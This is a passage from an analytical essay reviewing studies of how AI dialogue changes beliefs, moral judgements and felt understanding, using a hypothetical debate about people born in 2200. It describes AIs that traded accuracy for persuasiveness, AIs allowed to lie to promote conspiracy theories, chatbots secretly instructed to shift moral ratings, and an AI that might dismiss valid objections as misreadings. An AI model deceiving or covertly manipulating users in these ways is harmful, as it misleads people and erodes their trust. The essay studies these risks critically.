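The methods that made the AIs more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to instruct the model to use a lot of facts and evidence. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive,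 and had some of the AIs send that one. This raised the open models' persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce more and more evidence runs out of good evidence and starts using bad evidence. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have more good evidence to draw on, but an AI trained for persuasion could still have the same problem.

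People were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the experiments with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Their feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Researchers therefore shouldn't rely on people's own reports of whether they have learned something from an AI.

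*AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (2026) gives a starker example. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that was told to argue for or against it and allowed to lie. The AIs could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards. However, arguing against the theory more often produced large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the promotion.

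The most effective protection came from limits on what the AI would say. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

So people can respond to evidence and still have little defence against an AI that gives them bad evidence. Suppose the AI told Marta that a waste store will start leaking in 2240, when engineers expect it to last until 2600. If she changed her mind about step 2a because of that date, she would be responding to the content of the argument, as one would hope, but she would be wrong. One citizen is unlikely to catch the error, but an engineer could easily spot it if the AI had to add the date to a published argument tree.

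### How long the changes last

How long the effects lasted varied greatly. The change in conspiracy beliefs showed no detectable decline after two months. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the experiments with expert persuaders, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

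The longer delay may explain why less of the effect remained in the last case, but it can't explain why conspiracy beliefs changed more durably than political opinions. One reason may be that the conspiracy believers had picked the topic themselves and heard replies to their own evidence. Another may be that people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration, whereas someone who stops believing the moon landing was faked may not hear about it again for years. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

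Like Tom, a person can keep a new belief for a year without understanding the argument for it. Another citizen might remember every step of the argument about 2200 but gradually return to her old view because she keeps hearing good arguments for it. A follow-up survey would show that her belief change had faded, even though she now understood the question better than Tom did.

### Could the participants have explained why?

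If an AI's ability to persuade people depends on giving evidence, that suggests they are responding to what it says. The contrast between 10.9 and 3.8 points in *Just the Facts* supports this, despite its weaknesses. But someone can respond to a reason when they hear it and still fail Hills's test of understanding later.

Suppose a man believes that the moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave. The AI tells him that a horizontal rod held the flag out, and his confidence rating drops from 80 to 60, where it remains two months later. By then he may remember the rod well enough to explain it to his brother, or only that the AI had an answer for everything. His rating would be the same either way. To tell the difference, a researcher could ask him to explain the flag without help, then show him another suspicious photograph and see whether he looks for an ordinary physical cause.

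In the first study of *Just the Facts*, people whose belief had fallen wrote a sentence or two about what had persuaded them, and most mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims. But they wrote this straight after the conversation, and an AI sorted their answers by the kind of reason they gave, without checking whether those reasons were what had actually persuaded them.

Costello and colleagues also found in 2024 that after discussing one conspiracy theory, people believed others slightly less, by about three points on average. This could be a sign of transfer, since a person who understands why thousands of people could hardly keep a secret for fifty years can apply that reasoning to many alleged plots. But people might also just have become warier of conspiracy theories in general.

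The most suggestive evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, where participants also wrote mock social media posts. Their posts improved greatly after the AI argued against a theory but changed little after it argued for one. Participants had evidently taken something from the conversation that affected their own writing. Still, a better post may only reflect more caution about what to share, and writing one is easier than explaining to a sceptic why a theory fails.

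The participants also had a very different role from a citizen in drill-down. They gave reasons for their own beliefs and defended them against the AI's attacks, whereas the citizen looks for weaknesses in the AI's reasons. Even the participants who were told to expect a debate were defending their own theory, and nobody asked them to find the weakest step in the AI's case. A person asked to do that might be harder to persuade than these participants were, or might learn more even if the AI did persuade her.

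The AI's role was also different, because in nearly every version it was trying to persuade people. The exception is the version of *Just the Facts* in which the AI had instructions only to inform people about the evidence. It used much less flattery and rapport, which is how one would want an AI to answer Marta. But belief still fell by 11.6 points, so an AI that isn't trying to persuade may change people's minds about as much as one that is.

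## AI dialogues that change moral judgements

Evidence was a major reason AIs could talk people out of conspiracy theories, but there may be no decisive evidence on a moral question. If someone changes her mind after an AI's moral advice, the AI's reasons may have convinced her, or she may simply have taken its word. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

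### The laptop and the uncle

The dilemmas were everyday choices between a selfish option and a generous one. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than the AI but did not follow his advice more closely.

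The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an AI's track record matters. Participants judged a dilemma, then tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with instructions to be either useful or useless. The useless version told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38. Everyone then read sensible advice from the first study, presented as AdviceAI's, and judged the dilemma again. Selfish advice moved people's judgements by about 18 points whether AdviceAI had been useful or useless.

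So people were responding to something in the advice itself. It could have been the reasons, or just the fact that the advice looked sensible. The third study, with 663 people, was designed to find out which. All of them tried the useful AdviceAI first, and all of them then read a recommendation to make the selfish choice, in one of three versions:

- With good reasons, the AI argued that the extra $100 could pay for upgrades or education, and that the uncle would probably understand.
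- With no reasons, it made the recommendation and then neutrally retold the dilemma, to keep the length the same.
- With absurd reasons, it warned that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and it cited the predictions of mythical squirrels.

Landes and colleagues found that people who read no reasons moved 6.9 points towards the AI's advice, while those who read absurd reasons moved 6.9 points away from it. They found no significant difference between good reasons and no reasons.

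Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether a piece of advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They compare this to using AI-written code after a quick look for obvious errors. Absurd reasons, such as those involving sentient laptops, fail the check. The researchers had not predicted that such reasons would backfire, so they treat that result with caution.

Most participants said that the AI hadn't affected their answers. Those who read good reasons were more likely than the others to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers hadn't moved detectably further than those of people who read no reasons. A researcher who relied on these self-reports would have concluded that the reasons mattered.

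Judging by the published averages, people moved about ten points after good reasons and seven after none. That three-point gap could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the same figures puts the true gap between one point in favour of no reasons and seven in favour of good ones, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect.

The version without reasons may still have contained one, because it ended by mentioning the chance to get $300 online, which is the main reason for breaking the promise. Anyone can work out the rest, so people may only have needed prompting to take seriously a reason they already had. Few people could come up with the reasons for giving equal weight to the welfare of people born in 2200, so on that question a recommendation alone might influence people less, and the reasons might influence them more.

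Participants also could not question the advice about the laptop, which was a fixed text, although they had asked AdviceAI two questions of their own earlier. The study is therefore closer to a test of a fixed summary than of drill-down. Someone who asks why the uncle would understand has at least read the claim that he would, and she may notice that the answer is weak.

### Reasons as credentials

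Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, got a similar result with 1,269 people and a single dilemma about sacrificing someone to save others. Participants saw what looked like a screenshot of ChatGPT giving advice, with or without a short argument. The argument did not make them accept the advice more readily, and the same was true when the researchers said that the adviser was human. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice of any kind offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Wolff, whose doctoral dissertation reports four studies of moral advice, likewise thinks that people adopt an AI's advice to save effort.

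A neuroscience laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank found that reasons did make a supposed AI's moral judgements more influential. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 life-and-death dilemmas of the same type. In two of the groups, participants heard a synthetic voice they believed was an AI answer each dilemma before they did. On 12 of the dilemmas, its answer went against what most people consider right. For one of these groups, the voice also gave a sentence or two of reasoning, such as that one option would save more lives. The voice with reasons had more influence than the voice without them, by 0.8 standard deviations, and about as much as a video call in which the researchers' accomplices all gave the same answer.

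The experiment is hard to interpret. The paper describes the staged answers as following moral rules, but elsewhere it says that the AI's reasoning drew people away from rules and towards saving more lives. It is also unclear how the measure of conformity relates to the answers of people who heard no voice.

If the basic result is right, it may still be consistent with the result of Landes and colleagues. Many people would sell to the higher bidder, so a recommendation to do so looks sensible enough without a reason. An unexplained recommendation to do something most people think is wrong looks like a malfunction, but a reason makes it look deliberate. In interviews afterwards, people who had heard only the AI's answers called it a soulless machine or suspected that its developers hadn't finished training it. One participant who had also heard its reasons said that the fundamental principles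 were built into it, and agreed that it knew more about morality than they did.

That participant was deferring to the AI, having taken its reasons as evidence of expertise. The same could easily happen with an AI's conclusion about 2200. People would want reasons before accepting such a strange conclusion, but "a date is not a morally relevant difference" might impress them mainly because it sounds like something an expert would say.

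### Two AIs with rival principles

None of these participants could discuss a dilemma with the AI advising them on it. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, centred their experiment on such discussions. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules and treated some acts as wrong however much good they do. The other was utilitarian and judged acts by how much they add to everyone's well-being.

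In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the two AIs. Participants discussed each dilemma with it, in about two and a half exchanges on average, and then gave their own verdict. Two weeks later, they judged the same dilemmas again without an AI.

In each dilemma, someone could do harm for the sake of some benefit. In ten of them the benefit is large, so a utilitarian accepts the harm and a believer in strict rules rejects it. In the other ten the benefit is too small, and both reject the harm. This makes it possible to calculate two separate scores for each person. If *S* is the share of harmful acts she rejects when the benefit is small, and *L* the share she rejects when it is large, then:

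weight on consequences: *U* = *S* − *L*

weight on rules: *D* = *L* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with a small benefit and six of the ten with a large one has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86 (0.6/0.7). Her answers depend somewhat on the benefits, and when they don't, she nearly always rejects the harm.

The table gives the average scores on a standardised scale.

| AI and score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
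|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based AI: weight on rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based AI: weight on consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian AI: weight on rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian AI: weight on consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each group moved towards its AI's principle and didn't change significantly on the other one. Everyone in this experiment talked to an AI, so the gap between the two groups is the best measure of how well the changes lasted. After adjusting for where the groups started, 57% of the gap in the weight they gave to rules remained two weeks later, as did 83% of the gap in the weight they gave to consequences.

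Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the AI's arguments rather than merely gone along with them. The persistence does count against mere politeness, because nobody was arguing with participants when they last answered. But verdicts can last for other reasons. The dilemmas were the same each time, so participants could have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them to be consistent, or remembered what the AI recommended and still trusted it. Tom, who kept his new belief about 2200 for a year because of one phrase, would also look like a case of internalisation. Nobody asked participants to explain their verdicts or gave them an unfamiliar dilemma in the final round. A fifth of the original recruits also dropped out, and people who disliked arguing with their AI may have been more likely to leave.

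The second experiment came nearer to a test of transfer. Its 274 American participants included a control group that never talked to an AI. After discussing the dilemmas, people rated 11 proposed policies that the AIs had not been asked to discuss. People who had talked to the rule-based AI put more weight on rules than the control group did, and Lyu's analysis links this extra weight to less agreement with ten of the 11 policies. One of the ten would allow the torture of terrorists, which believers in strict rules could be expected to oppose. But the ten also included abortion rights, legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination and a ban on most private gun ownership, and moral rules don't obviously condemn restrictions on guns.

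Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They argue that people who worry about breaking a moral rule prefer to leave things as they are, because approving a new policy feels like taking an action. They may well be right, but that would be a general wariness of change, whereas a person who understood an argument for moral rules would oppose only the policies that broke them. The analysis also can't prove that the extra weight on rules caused the lower ratings, because the researchers randomly assigned people to an AI, not to a level of concern for rules.

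### Five minutes of pushing towards the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to make the same people judge some misdeeds more harshly and others more leniently. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated stories about eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each story, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the stories, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the person had given more than 5 and for strictness if they had given less than 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Participants then rated the story again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

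When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Average ratings of the control stories barely changed. Teng and colleagues say the effect lasted and grew.

But the chatbot always tried to move ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, through regression to the mean. A participant who gives the manager an 8 may have been in a severe mood or may have misread the story. If she rates him again, she will probably give a number closer to her usual view. The steady average for the control stories doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because falls in the high ratings and rises in the low ones would cancel out.

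Teng and colleagues address this by splitting the control stories into those people first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. Neither set changed significantly between the first and second ratings, but the ratings the chatbot had targeted did. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, though the effect for leniency is only just significant (p = 0.045).

Teng and colleagues' evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker, because it compares the second rating with the third. Over those two weeks the high control ratings fell, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The gap between the two sets was therefore narrowing, though Teng and colleagues read this as persistence. Both sets ended lower than they began, even though the chatbot had lowered only one of them. Measuring how much of the chatbot's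 effect was left would require comparing the whole change from the first rating to the third in both sets, which the paper doesn't do.

Choosing the direction of each push at random would have avoided the problem. Lyu and colleagues effectively did this by assigning people to an AI regardless of their starting views, so regression to the mean can't explain why their two groups moved apart.

Teng's participants also rated how much punishment each offender deserved. When the chatbot argued for leniency, these ratings didn't fall significantly, although people thought the acts less immoral than before. Someone who understood why an act was less wrong would probably also want a lighter punishment. But Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot had tried to change only the immorality ratings and that punishment is a separate judgement, so the result is only a hint that people had adopted a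 number without much of the reasoning behind it.

### Moved to opposite conclusions

Lyu's two groups differed only by chance. They discussed the same dilemmas with versions of the same model, but one group moved 0.83 points towards rules and the other moved 0.84 points towards consequences. When rules and consequences support opposite verdicts on a case, at most one verdict is right, so some of these people were probably moving towards wrong verdicts. Their scores don't distinguish them from people who were moving towards right ones.

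If a sound argument and an unsound one are equally likely to change a person's mind, her change of mind is no evidence that the argument she heard was sound. It also doesn't show that she understood a correct argument, because the argument may have been wrong. Suppose a government announces that 70% of the citizens who questioned its AI about people born in 2200 came to agree with the AI. That figure would mean little unless the government also knew how many people an equally capable AI could have persuaded of the opposite.

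In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, varying only the wording of the question. Without special instructions, ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others, and its advice influenced readers' judgements. The researchers analysed only the answers of the 41% of recruits who could correctly identify afterwards both who had advised them and which way the advice went.

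Still, people who move in opposite directions may both have understood what they heard. Suppose one AI gives Ines the best case for treating the unborn like children, and another gives Tom the best case for treating them like foreigners. Each might be able to explain the case well and apply it correctly to the leaking vault. They would disagree because each had heard only one case. It isn't foolish to be moved by good reasons when you have heard no others, and jurors who had heard only the prosecution would respond the same way. Lyu's scores are consistent with this explanation, since each group gave more weight to one principle without giving significantly less to the other.

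This is a good reply to the claim that people in these experiments understood nothing, but it doesn't make a change of mind evidence of understanding. It also shows that understanding one argument isn't enough to judge the conclusion. Ines could answer every question about her own case and still be no better placed than Tom to decide what to do about budgets.

Letting Ines and Tom question each other's AI could reveal more. If Ines understood her reasons, she should be able to say where Tom's reasons conflict with hers, whether or not she changed her verdict. If she had only been following the last adviser she spoke to, she would probably switch sides without being able to say why. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers in military dilemmas, advice shifted people's choices temporarily, but people often went back towards their first preference after hearing something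 different. They may have weighed both sides and found their first view better, or they may have been easy to push in either direction.

Dialogue may not change moral judgements equally easily in both directions. An AI that argued against a conspiracy theory produced large changes more often than one that argued for it, so the truth seems to have had some advantage. Landes's participants rejected at least the worst moral reasons. An experiment could look for a similar advantage in drill-down by having half the citizens question an AI that defends equal weight for people born in 2200, and the other half question an equally capable AI that attacks it. If deeper questioning helps people recognise the better argument, one AI should become more persuasive than the other as the sessions get longer. If neither does, the two cases may be equally strong, or questioning may not help people recognise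 the stronger one.

### A well-meaning AI that is wrong

Lyu and colleagues chose their AIs' principles, but an AI could also arrive at a false moral view that nobody intended and argue for it in good faith. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, warns that training AIs to be better at philosophy might make them better at persuading people of incorrect positions. This could go unnoticed because it is so hard to tell whether a philosophical position is correct.

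An AI that learned from philosophers' grades, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, could pick up good reasoning but also persuasive errors too subtle for the philosophers to catch. If it then graded its successors, it could pass those errors on. An AI with these errors would mislead people even if its developers had removed every hidden aim from it.

Human philosophers make persuasive mistakes too, but they disagree with one another, and few talk to more than a small part of the public. One AI could make the same mistake with every voter. Ines, Tom and Marta might then all accept the same bad step, and they would not find it by comparing their sessions.

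Drill-down should work better against an honest mistake than against deception. If Marta asks a well-meaning AI for the strongest objection to its view, it should try to give her one, and that may be enough for her to see the mistake. But the AI will also have a reply to the objection. If Marta treats the reply as Landes's participants treated advice about a laptop, she will accept it as long as it seems good enough.

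The forum post proposes a narrower use of AI, as an assistant for writing formal philosophical proofs. As a precedent, the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that certain assumptions about rational choice and unanimous preferences lead to judging outcomes by a weighted sum of people's welfare. A formal version of the argument about 2200 would have to give "affect" a single definition, which would reveal any switch between its two meanings. A computer could also check that the conclusion follows from the premises. But a proof checker can't determine whether the premises are true, including the claims that a date of birth makes no moral difference (1b) and that a government's duties to the living don't let it discount anyone else's welfare (3b). A persuasive AI could still talk people into accepting those claims.

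## Experiments that test what people have understood

To find out whether Marta understood the argument about 2200, a researcher would have to ask her to do something with it. The table lists five kinds of question, starting with the weakest test of understanding.

| Measure | Question about the argument |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | From 1 to 7, how well do you understand why budgets should give people born in 2200 equal weight? |
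| Recall | What two reasons did the AI give for counting a pound in 2200 for less than a pound today? |
| Explaining in one's own words | Your neighbour says economists discount the future, so the argument must be wrong. What would you tell him? |
| Transfer | For the same money, a government can prevent 900 cases of blindness this year or 1,000 in 2200. What does the argument imply? |
| Finding a planted flaw | Someone has changed one step in this copy of the argument so that the reasoning fails. Which one? |

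The blindness question has a definite answer. The argument favours preventing the 1,000 later cases, as long as the later programme is at least nine tenths as likely to work as the earlier one. Someone who has misunderstood step 4a may think blindness will matter less in 2200 because people will be richer.

That misunderstanding would also make a good planted flaw. A researcher could rewrite step 4a to say that people in 2200 will be richer, so their illnesses will matter less. The original step supports discounting only money, so the researcher can mark the answer without deciding what governments owe the unborn. She would also have to give some people an unaltered copy, because someone who objects to every step would catch the flaw whether or not they understood the argument.

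The ranking is approximate. Some people apply an argument well but explain it badly, and someone has to judge the explanations, ideally without knowing which participants talked to the AI.

### Why felt understanding misleads

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.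 It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, list several possible causes. People may notice a device's visible parts and forget the hidden ones, mistake being able to look something up for knowing it, or confuse what a thing does with how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to hear about radio waves.

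An AI that answers questions could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that the illusion will grow as outside information becomes easier to get, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Marta might know the conclusion of the argument about 2200, remember that the AI gave a reason for each step, and feel that she understands the argument.

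Trying to explain the argument would probably lower her confidence, but it might not show her what she was missing. In three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people, Meyers and colleagues found that explaining one thing made people feel they knew less about other things too. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, they rated their understanding of how snow forms lower than before. Two of the experiments had a comparison group that explained nothing, so rating the same things twice doesn't fully account for the drop. People seem to come away with a general sense of ignorance, whether or not they also identify particular gaps.

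It is unclear whether the illusion is as strong for moral arguments. An argument whose reasons rest on further reasons seems more like a mechanism than a list of capital cities, but it has no moving parts for people to misunderstand.

Research on AI explanations gives a more direct reason to distrust people's sense that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts of how an AI system had reached its decisions. Adding an AI-written explanation made them feel that they understood the system better and made them trust it more. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood an AI after seeing explanations of its behaviour, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. If a government asked citizens whether an AI had helped them understand its argument, people who would fail the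 blindness question could still say that it had helped a lot.

### Conversation compared with reading

In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how much people felt they had learned with how much they remembered. They gave 43 people five arguments for recycling or for public transport. Each argument included a fact, such as that recycling a ton of paper saves about 17 trees. Some read an essay, some talked to a chatbot and some played a text-based adventure game. All three formats contained the same five facts, and everyone took a multiple-choice quiz on them a day later.

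| | Chatbot | Essay | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people thought they had learned (out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.07 | 3.30 |
| Quiz score a day later (out of 5) | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.60 |

The game players thought they had learned the least, but they did better on the quiz than the essay readers. The chatbot group came first on both measures. In that group, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay readers and 14% of the game players.

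The quiz results are very weak evidence because each group had only 14 or 15 people. The chatbot group gave 41 right answers out of 70 and the essay group gave 29, but none of the differences in quiz scores was statistically significant. A few people with good memories could have produced that gap. The chatbot group may also have spent longer with the facts, since its conversations averaged nearly ten minutes, while the essay readers could finish in three minutes or less.

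Even a reliable difference would only have been in recall. Someone who remembers the 17 trees may not know how to decide whether recycling glass is worth the trouble.

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) ran a much larger comparison, with 375 people who held false beliefs about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. One group had three rounds of conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the myth they believed most strongly. Another group read a textbook-style passage of roughly the same length about their strongest myth. A third talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The table shows how strongly the people who completed every survey believed their myth, out of 100.

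| | Before | Just after | Ten days | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The dialogue reduced belief more than the passage did, both immediately and after ten days. By two months the difference was no longer statistically reliable, and Corbett and Tangen describe the two groups as converging. But the average gap barely narrowed, from ten points just after the session to nine points two months later. After adjusting for people's starting beliefs, the estimate at two months ranges from 17 points in the dialogue's favour to one point against it. A larger trial might have found that the advantage lasted.

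It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from conversation. The AI had each person's reasons for believing the myth and argued against them, whereas everyone read the same textbook passage, which addressed the myth only indirectly. A single tailored reply might have produced most of the advantage, as it seems to with conspiracy theories.

Corbett and Tangen measured belief, so their trial can't show whether the dialogue taught people more than the passage did. People in both conversation groups were more confident in their understanding than those who read the passage, but one of those groups had discussed cats and dogs and may have been rating its understanding of that topic.

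Corbett and Tangen also found no sign that correcting one myth weakened belief in the other 15 on their list. This was a harsh test of transfer, because knowing how much of the brain people use doesn't help anyone judge whether body language reveals lying. A fairer test would show people an advertisement for a pill that claims to activate the unused 90% of the brain, and ask what is wrong with it.

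### Correcting a misreading

The best evidence that a conversation can improve understanding comes from a study in which an AI scored people who had applied for a higher credit-card limit, and a chart showed how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the score. The chart doesn't show what would happen to the score if one of those facts changed. For example, if an applicant's number of loans lowered the score, it doesn't follow that more loans would have raised it, though a reader could easily think so.

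For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, and four of them made this kind of inference. People often kept their misreadings when the researchers gave them other charts containing the missing information. One person took a second chart as confirmation of a misreading of the first. A chatbot that answered each question with the right chart didn't reliably help either, because it never told people that they had misread the original.

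This is a problem for the simplest form of drill-down, because Marta could get correct answers to twenty questions and still misunderstand the step she started with.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks whether a question assumes something the chart can't show. If so, it explains why the chart can't answer the question, then provides one that can. They tested it online with 316 people. Some saw only a chart and a short note about it. Others could also talk to the full chatbot, or to a version that explained a chart's limits without providing another chart. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

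Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Half the participants had the chart described above, and the other half had curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact about them changed.

| Share of correct answers | Chart only | Chatbot explains limits | Full chatbot |
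|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart, all ten questions | 49% | 62% | 76% |
| Contribution chart, the six it couldn't answer | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| Curves, all ten questions | 40% | 49% | 72% |
| Curves, the six they couldn't answer | 16% | 34% | 61% |

These scores need careful interpretation, because a person who chose "cannot tell" every time would have got 60% overall, more than either group that had only a chart. The chatbot had spent several minutes telling people what the charts couldn't show, so it might just have taught them to choose that answer. But the full chatbot also raised accuracy on the four answerable questions by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of chart, and choosing "cannot tell" indiscriminately would have lowered it. People seem to have learned to read the charts better, and they could apply this to new applicants.

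The chatbot groups took about six minutes longer than the others, and the online experiment had no group that used an ordinary chatbot or read a list of common mistakes. A good leaflet might therefore produce some of the same gain. Participants also didn't find the charts significantly easier to understand after using the chatbot, so a survey asking how well they felt they understood the charts would have missed most of the improvement.

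The same method could help with the argument about 2200. Suppose Marta reads step 4a and asks how much less an illness will count in 2200. An ordinary chatbot might start explaining discount rates. A better one would notice the mistake behind her question, tell her that step 4a is about money, not illness, and direct her to step 1b.

With a moral argument, however, it is harder to tell a misreading from an objection. Xuan and colleagues wrote down in advance what each kind of chart could and couldn't show, and the chatbot checked questions against that list. An AI defending its own argument might decide for itself what counts as a mistake. When Marta asked whether step 3 gave foreigners full weight, it could have told her that she had misunderstood the step, even though she had found a problem with it. A published argument tree would make this harder to do unnoticed.

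### Help that stops when the AI does

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated help from an AI makes people better at a task without it. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each item with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The analysis covers the 67 of 105 recruits who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

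While people had the AI's help, their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone after talking to the AI, they did 15.3 points worse in week four than at the start. Nearly all of this decline was in spotting fakes.

The study had no untreated comparison group, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People who never talked to an AI might also have got worse by the third session, perhaps from boredom. The unaided test came at the end of an approximately 40-minute session, so some participants may just have been tired. The items also differed from session to session, and the last set may have been harder.

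Participants also judged items alone at the beginning of each session, before any help, which is a better test of lasting skill. Their accuracy on these items was 6.8 points lower in week four than at the start, with an interval from a 15-point fall to a gain of about two points. So there is no sign that people learned to spot fakes. Showing that talking to the AI made them worse at it would require a comparison group.

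Participants' average unaided accuracy didn't improve, but many thought they had learned something. Eighteen of the 67 doubted at first that the AI was teaching them anything and ended up more confident in it. One participant initially complained that the AI cited no sources, but by week four credited it with teaching them how to cross-check stories.

Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, instructed an AI to teach people rather than persuade them, as the AI in the previous experiment had been told to do. It led people through news articles on issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment, asked them open questions and avoided giving final answers. The researchers analysed 397 conversations with 152 people in the United States and India. Participants answered questions about the issue before and after the conversation, and rated their confidence in understanding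 it.

When explanation made up more of what the AI wrote, people's confidence rose more, but their knowledge did not detectably increase. Longer conversations went with larger knowledge gains only among people who felt capable of understanding politics and among people whose own messages contained more words such as "realize" and "understand".

All of these results are correlations, since nobody randomly varied the amount of explanation. A person may write "I understand" because she is already learning, in which case the reflection didn't cause the learning. Furniturewala and colleagues suggest that explanations add to knowledge by getting people to think harder, but the indirect effect they report is negative, which is hard to reconcile with this. They also had no group that only read the articles, so nobody can tell from their data whether the conversations were better than reading.

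### Noticing that an answer is wrong

An AI's explanation can also make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI solutions to problems, and some of the solutions were wrong. They saw a solution either alone or with the AI's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or a list of points for and against the solution.

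Which explanation worked best depended on how much people already knew. Those who could solve a problem themselves did very well with the summary. For those who were somewhat familiar with a problem but not confident, the summary worked worst of the three kinds of explanation and the points for and against worked best. People who had no idea how to solve a problem did better with any explanation than with none, and the points for and against made them less likely to accept a wrong solution.

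Most citizens who hear the argument about 2200 will be in one of the last two positions. They have views about fairness and may have heard of discounting, but they could not have built the argument themselves. A fixed summary gives them the kind of explanation that served the half-informed group worst. Drill-down could do better if the AI added the strongest objection to each step without being asked.

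This is still easier than finding a planted flaw, because a person can reject a wrong solution without knowing where it goes wrong. The person also depends on the AI to argue honestly against itself.

### Making the citizen do some of the work

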